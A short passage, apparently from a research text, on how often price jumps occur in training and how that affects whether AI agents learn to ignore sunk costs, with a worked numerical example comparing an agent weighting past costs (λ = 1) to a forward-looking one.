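The range of situations may matter most. Training, like selection, can do little about a mistake that rarely hurts performance. In the rising-price example, the agent with λ = 1 does 2 units worse than the forward-looking agent, but only when the price jumps to 12. The average difference is 0.002 units per project if that happens in one training project out of a thousand, and 0.5 units if it happens in one out of four. A developer can choose how often prices change and can make past costs uninformative. If the pressure toward forward-looking choice is real, agents that face more price jumps in training, with the same reward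 for finished projects and no penalty for quitting, should show a smaller λ on unfamiliar projects too.
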